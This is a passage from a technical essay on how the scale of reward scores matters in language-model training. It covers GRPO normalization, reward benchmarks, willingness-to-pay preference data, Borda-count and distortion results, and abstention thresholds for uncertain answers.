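The logarithm suits the aim that Wang and colleagues state, but it wouldn't suit a developer who just wants as many good responses as possible. For that developer there are only two outcomes, good and not good, so the plain probability is already a risk utility. If half of a policy's responses have a 90 per cent chance of being good and the other half have a 20 per cent chance, 55 per cent will be good on average. A policy whose responses all have a 50 per cent chance produces fewer good responses but has the higher average logarithm, −0.69 against −0.86.

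### Dividing by the spread

GRPO, a training algorithm that the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, rescales the scores automatically. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each score r with

(r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that positive affine transformations don't change the result of this normalization, so it removes each prompt's arbitrary unit as well as its arbitrary zero. In a group of two, the better response always gets +1 and the worse −1, so training uses only their order. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point and finds that in larger groups the division's effect varies irregularly with group size. In these larger groups, normalization preserves the relative sizes of the gaps: scores of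 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while 0, 1 and 4 become −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37.

Normalization also removes real differences between prompts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of responses, one scored 0, 0.5, 1 and the other 0.45, 0.5, 0.55. After normalization their scores are almost the same, although the responses in the first group differ far more in quality. The sum and the drug question would also come out the same, so correcting the sum would no longer count eleven times as much as avoiding dangerous advice. We can't tell from the comparisons why the medical gap was small. Normalization helps if labellers couldn't tell which answer was safe, but it exaggerates a trivial difference if the two answers really were almost equally good.

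A 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook with later additions, explains that rewards for very easy and very hard prompts can have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it can make training unstable. Without the division, the method is the same as RLOO, the algorithm in Razin and colleagues' main experiments, up to a constant factor.

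*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what the division does when answers are simply right or wrong. If p is the model's chance of solving a prompt, Dr. GRPO raises the average of p over prompts. With large groups, GRPO raises the average of

2 arcsin √p.

This increases with p, so the two methods agree about any single prompt. But its slope, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is about 10 when p is 1 per cent and 2 when p is 50 per cent. GRPO therefore gives about five times as much weight to a small improvement on a prompt the policy almost always fails as to one on a prompt it gets right half the time.

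This can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy solves each of two prompts 60 per cent of the time, and another solves one prompt every time and the other 18 per cent of the time. The first has the higher average success rate, 60 per cent against 59, but GRPO's objective is higher for the second, 2.01 against 1.77. Averaging the squares of success probabilities caused the same kind of error in the first section.

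*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing rewards by their standard deviation also amplifies any random errors in them. The smallest possible mean squared error of the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Normalization can therefore restore large updates where low variance would have slowed training, but those updates may be mostly noise. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* suggests setting a lower limit on the standard deviation so that tiny gaps don't become large ones.

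Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the spread as a way to set the size of each training step. In a simplified model, they prove that a prompt's objective curves less when its reward variance is low, so larger steps are safe there. They tested this on school maths problems with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. After 300 steps, accuracy on the training problems had risen about 3 percentage points more with the division than without it on the easy set, and about 7 points more on the hard set. The division made no clear difference for a larger model that could already solve most of its training problems. The proof that the division speeds up training assumes that learning from one prompt doesn't interfere with learning from another. Ge and colleagues found this nearly true at the start of training but no longer true by the end.

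Their rewards were all 0 or 1, whereas reward models give graded scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* accepts that dividing is often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards, but its training runs with graded rewards improved faster and peaked higher without it. This was a single diagnostic comparison, but it is closer to how developers use a reward model trained on human preferences.

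### What ranking benchmarks measure

Developers mostly choose reward models by their accuracy on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,865 prompts in six categories. For most prompts, the reward model scores one correct response and three wrong ones, and it passes if the correct one scores highest. This test is best-of-4 selection, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the result unchanged.

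The exception is a category called Ties, which has 102 prompts with several correct answers each, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. If "red" scores 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 2, the model meets both conditions. Raising "red" to 10 keeps the order but fails the second condition. Ties therefore tests the distances between scores, but only for answers to the same prompt.

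Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in both uses. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 responses. The link with performance in PPO training was much weaker across the 17 reward models tested. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and some of the top scorers produced bad ones. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to reward models built from a different base model than the language model being trained, so it isn't direct evidence that the distances caused the poor results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after training.

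An accuracy score doesn't measure the reward variance, which depends on both the language model and the reward model, or whether scores for different prompts share a unit. If someone multiplied a reward model's scores for all medical prompts by 100, its RewardBench 2 result would stay the same, even on Ties, and so would every best-of-n choice. But a policy trained on those scores with a penalty for moving away from the reference model would almost always give the top-scored answer to medical prompts, while staying much closer to the reference model on other prompts. The average score over all prompts would depend almost entirely on the medical ones.

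## Averaging over prompts and people: the willingness-to-pay experiment and distortion bounds

A developer releases one model to answer many prompts from many people, without knowing which prompt or user will come next. Choosing between models therefore means choosing between lotteries, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose 90 per cent of prompts are about cooking and 10 per cent are about law. A model that is good at cooking and bad at law offers a 90 per cent chance of a good recipe and a 10 per cent chance of bad legal advice. To compare it with a model that has the opposite strengths, the developer must weigh better recipes against better legal advice, and often one user's gain against another's loss.

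Most developers make this choice through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to comparisons and trains a policy on the model's scores. Labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, so they never say how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another.

### Two prompts and two developers

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that if the labels only record which of two answers to a prompt is better, no training method can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models.

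The proof uses only two prompts. Suppose one is a question about the dose of a medicine and the other is a request for a birthday poem, and two models differ only in their answers to these. Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose, and Model 2 writes the better poem. A developer who runs a health service would choose Model 1, while one who sells greeting cards would choose Model 2. Both developers agree on which dose is correct and which poem is better, so their labels are identical. Any algorithm given only the labels must therefore choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the developers agree about every pair of answers.

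The theorem matters only if no available model gives both the correct dose and the better poem. To check whether such trade-offs happen in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 per cent of the examples ended higher than it started. Since the model didn't train on these examples, some of the increases may reflect poor generalisation rather than a conflict between prompts.

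### One unit for all prompts

Whitfill and Slocum also work out what scale the developer would need. If the developer's preferences between models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there are scores r(x, y) such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher total

Σₓ Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y).

This result comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty, where a person picks an action without knowing the state of the world. Here the next prompt is the unknown state and the model is the action. A chatbot's scores have to depend on the prompt, because a good recipe is a bad answer to a legal question. The textbook version of the theory usually assumes instead that an outcome is equally good in every state.

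Two sets of scores r and r′ represent the same preferences between models exactly when

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The zero b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but the unit a must be the same for all of them. Suppose Model 1's answer about the dose scores 3 higher than Model 2's, and Model 2's poem scores 2 higher than Model 1's, so Model 1 has the higher total. Adding 10 to both poems' scores raises both totals by 10, so Model 1 stays ahead. Doubling both poems' scores instead increases Model 2's lead on the poem to 4, which gives Model 2 the higher total.

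Comparisons within a prompt don't determine the zero point of that prompt's scores, but this is harmless here. A problem arises when the unit of the scores varies between prompts, as it does when labellers find some prompts harder to judge than others. The formula also has no separate weight for how often users ask each question, so the scores must reflect frequency as well as importance.

### Does noise rescue the comparisons?

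The theorem assumes labels without errors, but real labels contain them, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the frequency of errors into distances between scores. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that RLHF must fail. A defender of RLHF can reply that the two developers' labels would differ once errors are included.

Suppose each developer values the more important improvement at 10 and the other at 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the health service's labellers would almost always pick the correct dose but would pick the better poem only 73 per cent of the time. For the greeting-card company's labellers, these rates would be reversed. With enough labels, the developers could recover the right trade-offs. But there is no obvious reason why people should make more mistakes about medicine when their employer sells greeting cards. The reply works only if labellers make fewer errors when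 the difference matters more, and errors mostly depend on how hard a difference is to see.

Whitfill and Slocum make the same point by comparing an obvious spelling mistake with dangerous health advice. Labellers would reject either one nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model would give the two corrections about equal weight.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They asked people directly how much various improvements were worth and found that the answers, taken over many pairs, didn't follow a logistic distribution. But the Bradley–Terry model only requires the errors on any given pair to be logistic. The true differences can have any distribution across pairs.

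### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask for willingness to pay. A labeller ranks two answers and then states the largest amount they would be happy to spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. Money gives every prompt the same unit, which a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't. If w is the stated payment for moving from answer y to answer y′, they fit the reward model by minimising the sum of

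[r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w]².

If the payments are accurate and cover every pair of answers to every prompt, maximising the average of these scores selects the developer's preferred model from any set of available models. The proof assumes that utility is linear in money, so the tenth dollar is worth as much as the first. This linearity must also hold for lotteries, so someone who would pay $5 to avoid a mistake that is sure to happen should pay 50 cents to avoid a 10 per cent chance of it. That is plausible for small sums but less so for dangerous medical advice.

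The CardinalPrefs dataset contains more than 25,000 judgments from five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience. The prompts and answers came from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. Labellers said that stating an amount added roughly 6 to 10 per cent to the time per example. Some measured against a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money, and the dataset includes both kinds of judgment.

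In an example with a high payment (6.34), the question was about common data structures and the worse answer was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In an example with a low payment (0.13), both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but the better one was more formal and informative. These amounts look sensible, though labellers agreed with each other only about 67 per cent of the time on a small shared set.

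The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from economics that hypothetical and real payments tend not to differ greatly. It wouldn't matter if labellers overstated every payment by the same factor, because the unit is arbitrary, but it would matter if they exaggerated more for some kinds of prompt than for others, for instance because it feels wrong to put a low price on safety.

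To test the data, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on ordinary comparisons, then used both to predict payments for new pairs. The model trained on payments had a mean squared error 56 per cent lower. The comparison favours that model because willingness to pay was both its training signal and the test standard. Least-squares training also fits the overall scale of a model's predictions, which lowers the error even if the model learns little about individual pairs. The result therefore can't show that the payments measure importance correctly.

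### Three experiments

The experiments compare DPO with cardinal DPO (CDPO), a version for payments. DPO uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to score each answer from the policy's probabilities. The score is β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a constant for the prompt. DPO fits the differences between these scores to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, while CDPO fits the same differences to the stated payments by least squares.

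The first experiment is the most direct test of the theorem. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. Labellers also judged each prompt separately, both by picking the better answer and by stating a payment. Each method then adjusted only the weight on one model in a mixture of the two. Here, DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, while CDPO favours the model with the larger total payment. If one model's advantage is worth 100 on one prompt and the other's is worth 0.2 on each of the remaining two, DPO picks the second model and CDPO picks the first.

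CDPO chose the preferred model in 90.27 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.29 per cent. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. Some cases counted for both because labellers could like the two models equally. The 7-percentage-point difference comes from a net 28 cases. It is statistically significant, but Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

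The second experiment used simulated preferences, with an existing reward model supplying the "true" scores. Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with each method. They gave CDPO the exact difference between the two scores in each pair, and told DPO only which score was higher. CDPO's gain in average true reward over the starting model was 50 per cent larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with large score differences. This shows that knowing the distance between scores is valuable when the distance is exact, but human payments measure it inexactly.

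The third experiment trained the same language model on the real CardinalPrefs data. The first five rows below show how often each trained model favoured the better answer in new pairs.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
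| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO doesn't get more pairs right, but it does better on those with a high willingness to pay and worse on style, as one would expect. The second row again uses willingness to pay as the standard. In the third, a separate model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the importance of each difference instead, and CDPO is ahead by 3 points. Both methods are close to 50 per cent in the first row, so neither model learned to predict the labellers' choices much better than chance.

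Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts on which a model competes against GPT-4. CDPO's win rate was about 2 percentage points higher than DPO's, a relative increase of 55 per cent because both models very rarely won. The paper doesn't give a margin of error for this gap. On tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, the two methods differed by less than half a point. The size of CDPO's advantage also depended heavily on the KL penalty. With a tenth of the penalty weight, CDPO scored 75.6 per cent in the second row and DPO scored 47.2.

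The first experiment is good evidence that stated payments help choose between models when prompts conflict. There is still little evidence that they improve a trained chatbot.

### When users disagree

Whitfill and Slocum assume that only the developer's preferences count, so they treat disagreement between labellers as a calibration problem. They divide each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, which gives every labeller the same typical payment. This scaling makes a strong assumption if the developer wants to benefit users on average, because some people may care more about the answers than others.

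The same difficulty is more severe with ordinary comparisons. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1, and the other 40 per cent prefer B by 0.9. B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness β, so a user who prefers A by d picks it with probability σ(βd).

| Sharpness β | First group picks A | Second group picks A | A's share of all comparisons |
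|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 43% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 16 | 83% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | under 0.1% | 60% |

The users' utilities are the same in every row. With a sharpness of 5, A wins 38 per cent of comparisons and a reward model correctly scores B higher. With a sharpness of 50, A wins 60 per cent and gets the higher score, so users who make fewer mistakes lead the reward model to the worse answer. When β is small, σ is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, so someone with a strong preference shifts the total more than someone with a weak one. When β is large, almost everyone picks their favourite every time, so the total depends only on how many users prefer each answer.

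A reward model can't detect the problem from these data, because a share of 60 per cent could also come from users who all slightly prefer A and often make mistakes. Some developers discard even more information. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the developers of many prominent systems collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority vote. A 60 to 40 win for A then looks the same as a unanimous one.

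### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two answers, a reward model fitted to comparisons from a mixed population ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another. Ordinal tree search also uses this score to compare moves.

The proof assumes unlimited data and lets each answer have any score. It uses the property, mentioned earlier, that a Bradley–Terry fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual average win rate. The predicted win rate rises with an answer's score, so of any two answers, the one with the higher score must also have the higher actual win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality back to Ernst Zermelo, whose paper on chess came up in the section on game theory.

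Reward models can therefore favour compromises. Suppose 60 per cent of users value three answers A, B and C at 1, 0.2 and 0, and the other 40 per cent value them at 0, 0.5 and 0.3. All the users choose without error.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and it beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But B beats C unanimously, which raises B's average win rate to 70 per cent, above A's 60, so the reward model gives B the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that a reward model can rank answers differently from average utility even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

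Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain why the two rankings differ. For each user, the Borda count replaces an answer's utility with its percentile among all the answers, so a user's top answer counts the same whether they find it vital or only slightly better than the rest. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and most of its customers have high incomes. These students slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. A minority would benefit enormously from the information, but the reward model learns to give answers that include it lower scores. They point out that giving extreme preferences their full weight is also risky, because a small group with intense dislikes could then control the result.

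The Borda count ranks answers by average utility if users' utilities differ from the average by random amounts that are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition, because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is the corresponding result for prompts.

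The same effect occurs when developers mix two kinds of label. In an Anthropic dataset, some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7 per cent of the time, while one trained on both kinds did so 25.1 per cent of the time. They also trained a model that gives each answer a distribution of scores, to represent the disagreement in the labels. Judging answers by the bottom of this distribution reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

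### Distortion

The Borda result says which ranking a reward model learns, but not how much users can lose from it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by the ratio

distortion = (average utility of the best available policy) / (average utility of the trained policy).

A method's distortion is the worst value of this ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

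The result assumes that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every user chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness β. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, so it leaves out trade-offs between prompts. Because distortion is a ratio of utilities, it also needs a meaningful zero, which an interval scale lacks. If every utility in a population were 0.1 or 0.2, adding 0.5 to each would lower the worst possible ratio from 2 to about 1.2 without changing anyone's preferences between lotteries.

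If each user compared every pair many times, a developer could fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person, recover everyone's utilities up to a constant and choose the best policy. Gölz and colleagues show that this is impossible if each user makes only one comparison. Every method then has a distortion of at least

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Suppose users pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99 per cent of comparisons. This makes β about 4.6 and D about 2.34.

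The proof constructs a population whose comparisons give no information about which answer is best. With β at 4.6, suppose 18.7 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special answer and the majority picks it 39 per cent of the time, so overall it wins 50 per cent of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other, so no method can find the special answer from comparisons except by luck. Yet its average utility is 0.187, against 0.081 for each of the others. That ratio of about 2.3 approaches 2.34 as the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero.

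### RLHF, DPO and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF, DPO and Nash learning with this limit. In their model, DPO gives the same policy as RLHF and so has the same distortion. Nash learning, proposed by Munos and colleagues, looks for a policy that no other available policy beats more than half the time. The table gives the bounds for large β.

| Method | No limit on moving from the reference model | KL divergence limited |
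|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |

The proof for Nash learning is short. A user's chance of picking one answer over another isn't a linear function of the two utilities, but Gölz and colleagues bound it by one. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

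σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Now let u come from the Nash policy and v from the best available policy, and average over users and answers. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero, and so is the average of the right-hand side. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. This factor equals D, so no method can guarantee a smaller factor in the worst case when each user makes one comparison.

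RLHF can do much worse because it compares two answers indirectly, through their results against other answers. Take β = 4.6 again and three answers, a, b and c. Suppose 95 per cent of users value them at 0.22, 0 and 1, and 5 per cent value them at 0, 1 and 0. Suppose also that c makes up about 98 per cent of the answers in the training data, so almost every comparison of a or b is against c. Answer a beats c 5.1 per cent of the time. Answer b beats c 5.9 per cent of the time, mostly because the few users who value b at 1 almost always choose it. The reward model therefore scores b above a, even though the average utility of a is 0.21 and that of b is 0.05.

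This does no harm if the policy can move to c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the reference model almost never produces c and the KL limit keeps c rare, the choice is between a and b. RLHF moves the policy towards b, although a has four times the average utility. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 70 per cent of the time.

In this example, the answers in the training data are very different from those the reference model gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. Haghtalab, who worked on the original bounds, also co-wrote this reply. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and find that, in a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between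 an answer's probability in the training data and its probability under the reference model. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is of order β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

The reply addresses most of the concern about RLHF. Developers can avoid a large mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train, while those who reuse an old dataset have less protection. The basic limit remains, because even a matched dataset may consist entirely of comparisons in which either answer is equally likely to be preferred.

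Gölz and colleagues also apply their bounds to Chatbot Arena, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' comparisons of whole chatbots. Each comparison comes from a random user with a random prompt, so the ranking averages over both. For large β, the top-ranked chatbot could have only about 1/β the average utility of another. Arena also shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, and the distortion has no limit for some ways of choosing the pairs.

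### How bad is it in practice?

Worst cases may be rare, and these methods can have much lower distortion on actual populations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. It treated the ratings as utilities and gave the training methods only one simulated comparison per person. In the main test, the simulated choice was always the coffee the person had rated higher, with ties broken at random. This corresponds to an infinite β, so the theoretical bound is also infinite.

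Brodkey and colleagues recorded the distortion for the worst-off of six overlapping groups, such as people with children or people who work from home. This averaged 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got a little under 80 per cent of what the best fixed policy would have given it. Offering everyone a randomly chosen coffee gave 1.12. Nash learning improved the average over the whole population but left several groups worse off than random choice did.

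Their own method learns a policy that can give different groups different answers, and it reduced the figure to 1.08. In theory, it gives every group the same guarantee D that Nash learning gives the population, and a distortion close to 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows. Knowing who is asking therefore makes up for some of the missing information about how strongly people prefer an answer, because people who want the same thing don't have to trade their gains against each other. The developer still has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones a user belongs to.

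The coffee study could measure distortion only because people had rated each coffee on a numerical scale. Averaging those ratings assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5, and that each step is worth the same to everyone.

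## Answer or abstain: reward scores and choices between lotteries

A chatbot can face a lottery even with one user and one prompt, because its answer may be wrong. It can answer and take that risk, or abstain by replying "I don't know". Labellers will mostly agree that a right answer is better than abstaining and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. But this ranking doesn't determine how confident the chatbot should be before it answers.

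### The confidence at which answering pays

Let R, A and W be the scores of a right answer, abstaining and a wrong answer. If the answer is right with probability p, answering scores pR + (1 − p)W on average. This is more than A when

p > (A − W) / (R − W).

The fraction on the right is the abstention threshold. It equals the risk utility of abstaining that a standard gamble would measure on a scale where a wrong answer is 0 and a right one is 1. The ranking only requires A to lie between W and R, so the threshold can be anything between 0 and 1. Two chatbots could use scores that agree with every labeller's ranking, yet one might answer whenever it is at least 1 per cent sure and the other only when it is at least 99 per cent sure.

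All three scores belong to the same prompt, so the prompt's arbitrary zero and unit cancel out of the fraction. Bradley–Terry scores are therefore more likely to work here than in the last section, where the unit could differ between prompts.

The threshold for answering affects training even if nobody calculates it. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain type of question right 70 per cent of the time, and a right answer scores R, a wrong answer W and an abstention A. Training that maximises the average score will push the chatbot to answer these questions if 0.7R + 0.3W is more than A, and to abstain if it is less.

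### Thresholds from choice frequencies

Suppose labellers prefer the right answer to abstaining in 90 per cent of comparisons, and prefer abstaining to the wrong answer equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both reward gaps are log 9, or about 2.2, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above 0.5. This threshold is the same whether the wrong answer contains a typo or a dangerous dose, as long as labellers choose at these rates.

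Labellers may reject the dangerous dose more consistently than the typo, which would raise the threshold. The right answer's win rate against abstaining is 90 per cent throughout the table.

| How often abstaining beats the wrong answer | Gap between them | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.76 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.81 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 0.86 |

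Each extra nine in the win rate adds only about 2.3 to the reward gap. A threshold of 0.95 requires the larger gap to be 19 times the smaller one (0.95/0.05). If the smaller gap is about 2.2, the larger must be about 41.7, which means abstaining would have to win all but about one in 10¹⁸ comparisons with the wrong answer.

No dataset can show a frequency this close to certainty. If a million labellers all preferred abstaining, we could be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in a million people would disagree, which puts the threshold above 0.85, but we couldn't tell from the data whether it was 0.86 or 0.9999. With no votes for the wrong answer, the threshold would also depend on when the engineers stopped training.

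Misclicks lower the maximum threshold. If labellers press the wrong button once in a hundred times, no reply can win more than 99 per cent of its comparisons, so the threshold in this example can't exceed 0.68, however dangerous the dose. Whitfill and Slocum had made a similar point about spelling mistakes and medical advice, which labellers reject equally often.

The threshold also depends on the assumed distribution of errors. With Thurstone's normal distribution, frequencies of 90 and 99 per cent give a threshold of 0.64 instead of 0.68. For a threshold of 0.95, abstaining would have to win all but about one in 10¹³⁰ comparisons.

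There are two ways to get a high threshold from realistic frequencies. The first is a smaller gap between the reward scores for the right answer and for abstaining. If the right answer beats abstaining only 55 per cent of the time, a threshold of 0.95 requires abstaining to beat the wrong answer 97.8 per cent of the time, a rate that could be measured with a few thousand labels. But labellers would have to find it hard to choose between a correct answer and no answer, which is unlikely when the answer is useful.

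The second is to fill the large gap with intermediate replies, such as a slightly wrong dose, then a somewhat worse one. If each reply beats the next 90 per cent of the time, 19 steps add up to the required gap, and every frequency is easy to measure. But this method counts how many steps labellers can tell apart, and a long series of cosmetic faults could have as many of those as the path from a safe dose to a lethal one.

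### When the reward model can't check the answer

So far the reward model has given right and wrong answers different scores. If it can't tell them apart, it gives them all the same score, which depends on how often answers of this type beat abstaining. Suppose a fraction p of them are right, and the labellers know which ones. With win rates of 90 per cent for right answers and 1 per cent for wrong ones, answering wins

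0.90p + 0.01(1 − p)

of its comparisons with abstaining. If these are the only comparisons, the reward model scores answering higher when this share is above one half, which happens when p is above 0.55.

Even if wrong answers never won a comparison, the threshold for answering would rise only to 0.56. Each label counts as one vote, so a lethal answer loses a comparison by at most one vote. Training on these scores would teach a chatbot to give medical advice that is wrong four times in ten.

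### Stating the penalty instead

Developers can avoid inferring the distances by announcing them. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive average score when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.9 requires 9 and 0.95 requires 19. The instructions would state both the threshold and the penalty, as some school and university entrance exams do.

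Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Abstaining then scores the same as a wrong answer, so the threshold for answering is 0, and any guess that might be right is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks are graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 that may still score "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up facts.

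With these penalties, the grader only has to decide whether an answer is right, and whoever chooses t sets the distances between the scores. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary or even random thresholds as long as the instructions state them, since one model could then do best at every threshold. That seems reasonable for a benchmark, but the developer of a medical chatbot still has to decide which threshold it should use when the user doesn't give one.

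A threshold also helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers whenever it is 95 per cent sure, but only 80 per cent of those answers are right. With a penalty of 19 for each wrong answer, it loses an average of 3 points per answer and would do better to always abstain. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards, so the training meant to teach a model when to abstain may also make its confidence less reliable.

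### The lottery test in Utility Engineering

Researchers have tested on language models whether a scale built from choice frequencies can serve as risk utility. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and required a reply of "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, which gave a choice frequency for each pair.

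To turn these frequencies into scores, they used a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean μ and variance σ². The model prefers x to y with probability

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The means are the scores. Allowing the variances to differ means that the model can be hesitant about some outcomes and decisive about others.

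The language models then compared lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of $0, with other options in the same way, which gave each lottery a score U(L). If the scores are risk utilities, U(L) should equal the probability-weighted average of the scores of the lottery's outcomes. For example, if $100 scores 1 and $0 scores −1, this lottery should score 0, so a score of 0.4 would be an error of 0.4. The test therefore depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

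More capable models had a smaller mean absolute error, and the error's correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about −0.9. In the published plots, the errors run from roughly 1 for the weakest models to 0.3 or 0.4 for the strongest, while most scores lie between −3 and 3. Mazeika and colleagues also used events without stated probabilities. For example, a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should score about the same as the average over the possible Democratic candidates, weighted by their chances. For these events, the correlation was weaker, at −0.68.

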